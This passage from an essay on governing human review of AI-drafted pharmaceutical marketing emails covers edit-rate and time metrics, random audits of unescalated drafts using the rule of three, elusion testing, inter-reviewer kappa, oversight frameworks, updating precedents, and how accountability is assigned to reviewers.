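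The share of drafts that reviewers change is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the hardest to interpret. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer may make few edits because the AI is accurate or because the reviewer isn't looking closely. It also cites a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures, in which the human staff were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Someone therefore has to examine a sample of the changes and decide whether the AI or the reviewer was right.

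*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent changes don't prove good review either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The page references in the medical reviewer's records would make that audit easier.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. On this view, someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing it. That inference is reasonable over thousands of drafts but not over a few dozen. If each draft has a 1% chance of a serious error, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no serious errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). Planting errors in drafts gives an answer sooner because the company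 knows exactly how many there were to find.

Time to decision matters because people are tempted to go around a slow rule. But a company shouldn't simply try to reduce it, as Lijo (2026) shows in *Counting the Bandages*. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. Judged by time alone, the worse review would have counted as an improvement. The experiment used AI reviewers, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

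Lijo suggests reporting time and errors together. If a change to the rule saves 18 minutes per draft but lets through three more errors per 100 drafts, it saves time overall only if dealing with each error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours. The company can then ask whether it could correct an email sent to 20,000 doctors in less time than that, and whether staff time is the main thing it should count.

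### Checking what nobody escalated

A drug company could copy the way cervical screening laboratories check their work. A technician examines each slide and passes abnormal ones to a supervisor. Under a New York State standard from Wadsworth Center (2016), laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that each technician judged negative. They choose these at random from the whole caseload, including patients at higher risk, and the re-examination counts towards the workload limit of whoever does it. The workload rule is worth copying too, because otherwise a company may add an audit to the medical reviewer's week without removing other work.

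Suppose a physician checks 300 randomly chosen emails that nobody escalated and finds no serious errors. If 1% of all unescalated emails contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

More generally, the upper limit after n clean items is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean items. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the same "rule of three" when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect. Lijo applies the rule to AI drafts. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and it takes 352 clean drafts to show that the error rate is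 below that level.

One error in 300 items raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the company would need to check about 475 items in total and find no further errors.

The rule of three also assumes that the physician would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the auditing physician catches only a third of errors, as the doctors who reviewed messages to patients did, finding no errors in 300 emails supports an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, not 1%. The auditor should therefore work from the trial report and the list of approved facts, and have more time than the original reviewer had.

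The items must also be reasonably independent. Three hundred emails could be forty variants each of seven or eight originals, and an error in one sentence appears in every variant that uses it. In that case the company has effectively reviewed only seven or eight emails. It should sample originals first, then a few variants of each.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items a week, a 10% sample of the 900 routine items is 90 a week. At that rate, the company would review 300 items in under a month but need almost eight months to review 3,000. Reviewing these items costs more than the losses it prevents, so the company is mainly paying for information. It could reasonably start with a larger sample and reduce it once it had an answer.

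The company needs to know both the error rate among unescalated items and the share of all errors that the rule fails to escalate, because the first can be low even when the second is high. In the same example, only 0.1% of the routine items contain a serious error, yet the rule fails to escalate about a third of all errors.

#### A sample from a patent case

Lawyers in the United States use this kind of sampling, which they call elusion testing, to check whether a search has missed relevant documents. In the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents that its searches had not selected or that it had judged irrelevant, and found two that were relevant. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master, calculated that this 0.08% rate implied about 530 relevant documents among 662,502.

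O2COOL then proposed another search term, which found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the sample and in July 2023 ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents (*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*).

The order was sensible, but the 28 missing documents are weak evidence that the sample was unreliable. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Finding two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is also consistent with there being anywhere from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole set, so finding 28 more is no surprise. A random sample can estimate how many items a rule has missed, but it is a poor way to find them. Once the drug company knows that one email wrongly said "works from the first dose", it should search every email it has sent for that phrase and similar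 ones.

### Do reviewers escalate the same drafts?

Suppose two marketing managers separately apply the rule to the same 100 drafts.

| | Second manager escalates | Second manager clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager escalates | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First manager clears | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 drafts, or 80%. But they would often agree even if each chose 30 drafts at random. Both would escalate 9% of drafts by chance (0.3 × 0.3) and both would clear 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so their expected agreement would be 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close. Using the formula in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, it is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

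(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The table is more useful than the labels given to kappa values. It shows that if only one manager is on duty, a third of the drafts that the other would have escalated are not escalated. A kappa of 0.52 is weak on the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests* and moderate on the one in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which describes its categories as arbitrary.

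Kappa also depends on how common escalation is. If both managers escalated two drafts, both cleared 78, and each escalated ten that the other cleared, they would agree on 80% of the drafts, but kappa would be only about 0.05. For this reason, *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests* reports percentage agreement beside kappa. A company should report both and have someone read the 20 disputed drafts, because neither number shows whether the managers disagree about the rule's wording or about the medicine.

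### What recent frameworks ask for

Companies can choose from several ready-made lists of what to record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for describing who monitors an AI system, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do about a problem. The template distinguishes between oversight of individual outputs, oversight of patterns across many outputs, and checks on legal compliance.

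In one radiology case, AI flags possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist reading a scan can override the AI and documents any clinically significant disagreement. Senior radiologists and safety staff then review the combined record, including how often the AI raises an alert, clusters of overrides, near misses and changes in reporting times. They do this weekly or monthly, and after any incident, software update or sudden change in performance. They can restrict the AI to certain uses, suspend it or demand retraining.

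The drug company could copy this division of work. A medical reviewer who rejects "fast" may not know that two colleagues rejected "rapid" and "quick" the week before. Someone who reads all three decisions could instruct the model to stop making speed claims.

Poursoltan and colleagues, mainly at the University of California San Diego, suggest that when clinicians review AI drafts before use, hospitals log acceptances, edits by type, review time, overrides and safety-related errors. Based on these records, a hospital might change the prompt, identify tasks that need closer scrutiny or restrict the AI in riskier settings. They say that when AI talks to patients directly and staff review only some conversations, the hospital should also record missed and delayed escalations. It may then need to revise its escalation criteria or narrow what the AI may discuss.

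In silent deployment, a system runs in the background and staff compare its output with a reference standard without acting on it. A company could test a new escalation trigger this way by keeping the old rule in force for a month while software records which drafts the new trigger would have escalated. A physician would examine the drafts on which the two differed.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) contains a checklist and a longer "Portfolio of Measures". The checklist covers whether an organisation has defined the level and type of human supervision, and whether supervisors can override the system. Under "human control", the portfolio includes a policy on which sensitive decisions must involve human judgement and a requirement that overseers actively review or challenge outputs. Other entries cover preset thresholds for escalation, periodic review of policies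 on restricted content, and checks on whether human moderators rely too much on the system.

None of these publications shows that its recommendations reduce errors in a working organisation. Gaube and colleagues had co-authors fill in their template on paper for radiology, hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery. Poursoltan and colleagues call their examples illustrative. Prégent and Grinbaum tried their materials in eleven training sessions with 432 participants, more than half of them engineering students at one session, and did not measure what participants learned. Some participants wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once, and the exercises limit them to eight. A company will probably learn more by starting with the five measures above and reviewing the results every month than by recording dozens that nobody reviews.

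### Precedents and revisions

The company needs to maintain its file of precedents, such as its decision on "three-month trial". A precedent should settle a new draft only if the recorded reason still applies, and anyone who departs from it should record how the new draft differs. Otherwise the company may treat one hurried approval as permanent permission.

When the company reruns the old cases under a revised rule, some answers should change, but an unexpected change may reveal a drafting mistake.

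A precedent can become outdated when the evidence behind it changes. Suppose the company rejected the word "fast" because the investigators first measured blood pressure at week four. A later trial measures it daily, and the regulator adds the result to the label. The company should reopen every decision that relied on the old report, which is much easier if each reviewer recorded the page and version they consulted.

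Four events should reopen the rule without waiting for the next scheduled review:

- **A new model.** The 300 clean emails were evidence about the old model, so the company should return to heavier sampling. The same applies to a major change in the prompt.
- **A new label.** The list of approved facts may be wrong, and so may every decision based on it.
- **A new law or code.** The company may have to send some items to a particular person, or may no longer have to.
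- **An incident.** The company should find out whether someone broke the rule, the trigger missed the draft or the specialist missed the error, because each calls for a different repair.

An incident needn't lead to a stricter threshold. If the medical reviewer saw the draft and overlooked a wrong dose, sending the reviewer more drafts could make the next mistake more likely. A falling error rate may mean that the rule works, but it may also mean that marketing has asked for simpler emails or that a tired auditor is missing errors.

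It should be easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. Any medical, legal or regulatory reviewer could be allowed to require review of a whole category of drafts, as long as the requirement ends on a set date, say two weeks later. Only the chief medical officer, or someone else outside marketing, should be able to relax the threshold, and only after seeing a sample of items that nobody escalated. Marketing should be able to propose the change and supply evidence about delays, since the delays affect it heavily.

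### Who takes the blame?

The same records can also be used against reviewers. Suppose the medical reviewer approves all forty emails in two hours, without the trial report. A doctor complains about one that contains the word "fast", and the company finds the reviewer's name beside the approval. The reviewer did approve the email, but other people allowed only three minutes for each one and failed to arrange access to the report.

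M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest a failure, who takes the blame and so protects the system and its designers. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's 2019 paper in warning that organisations can make overseers responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and can then make them scapegoats.

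An organisation can fairly hold a reviewer responsible only if the reviewer had the time, the information and the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the AI must not harm the reviewer's career, which could happen if managers judged reviewers by how many items they cleared. The organisation can check these conditions from its own records. If the median reading time is three minutes and a competent reviewer needs twelve, it has evidence of a staffing problem before anything goes wrong.

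Measures of how well the rule works can create the same pressure if managers use them to rank individuals. A marketing manager criticised for false escalations will send fewer doubtful drafts for review. A medical reviewer judged by the share of drafts changed can raise that share with trivial edits. It is safer to use the figures mainly to adjust rules and workloads, and to examine actual decisions before criticising anyone.

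There is also a serious argument for naming a person on each approval. If nobody is named, each person can assume that someone else opened the trial report, and if the company blames "the process" for every error, nobody has much reason to check. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for a hiring case, they found, on paper rather than by observing a failure, that responsibility could become diffused between the two designated overseers. This is a familiar risk, and UK certification requires one doctor or pharmacist to sign for the same reason.

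However, naming a reviewer doesn't guarantee that they will check the content. In the Georgia divorce case, both the lawyer and the judge signed an order that cited nonexistent court decisions. A named reviewer has a reason to check, but also needs the time and documents to do so.

The company can keep the benefit of a named reviewer by naming a second person with a different duty. The medical reviewer is responsible for checking the claim against the trial report, and the head of medical affairs is responsible for making sure the reviewer has the report, enough time and the authority to reject the claim. If the reviewer returns forty drafts unread because two hours isn't enough, the head of medical affairs has to find another reviewer, delay the campaign or tell marketing to produce fewer variants.
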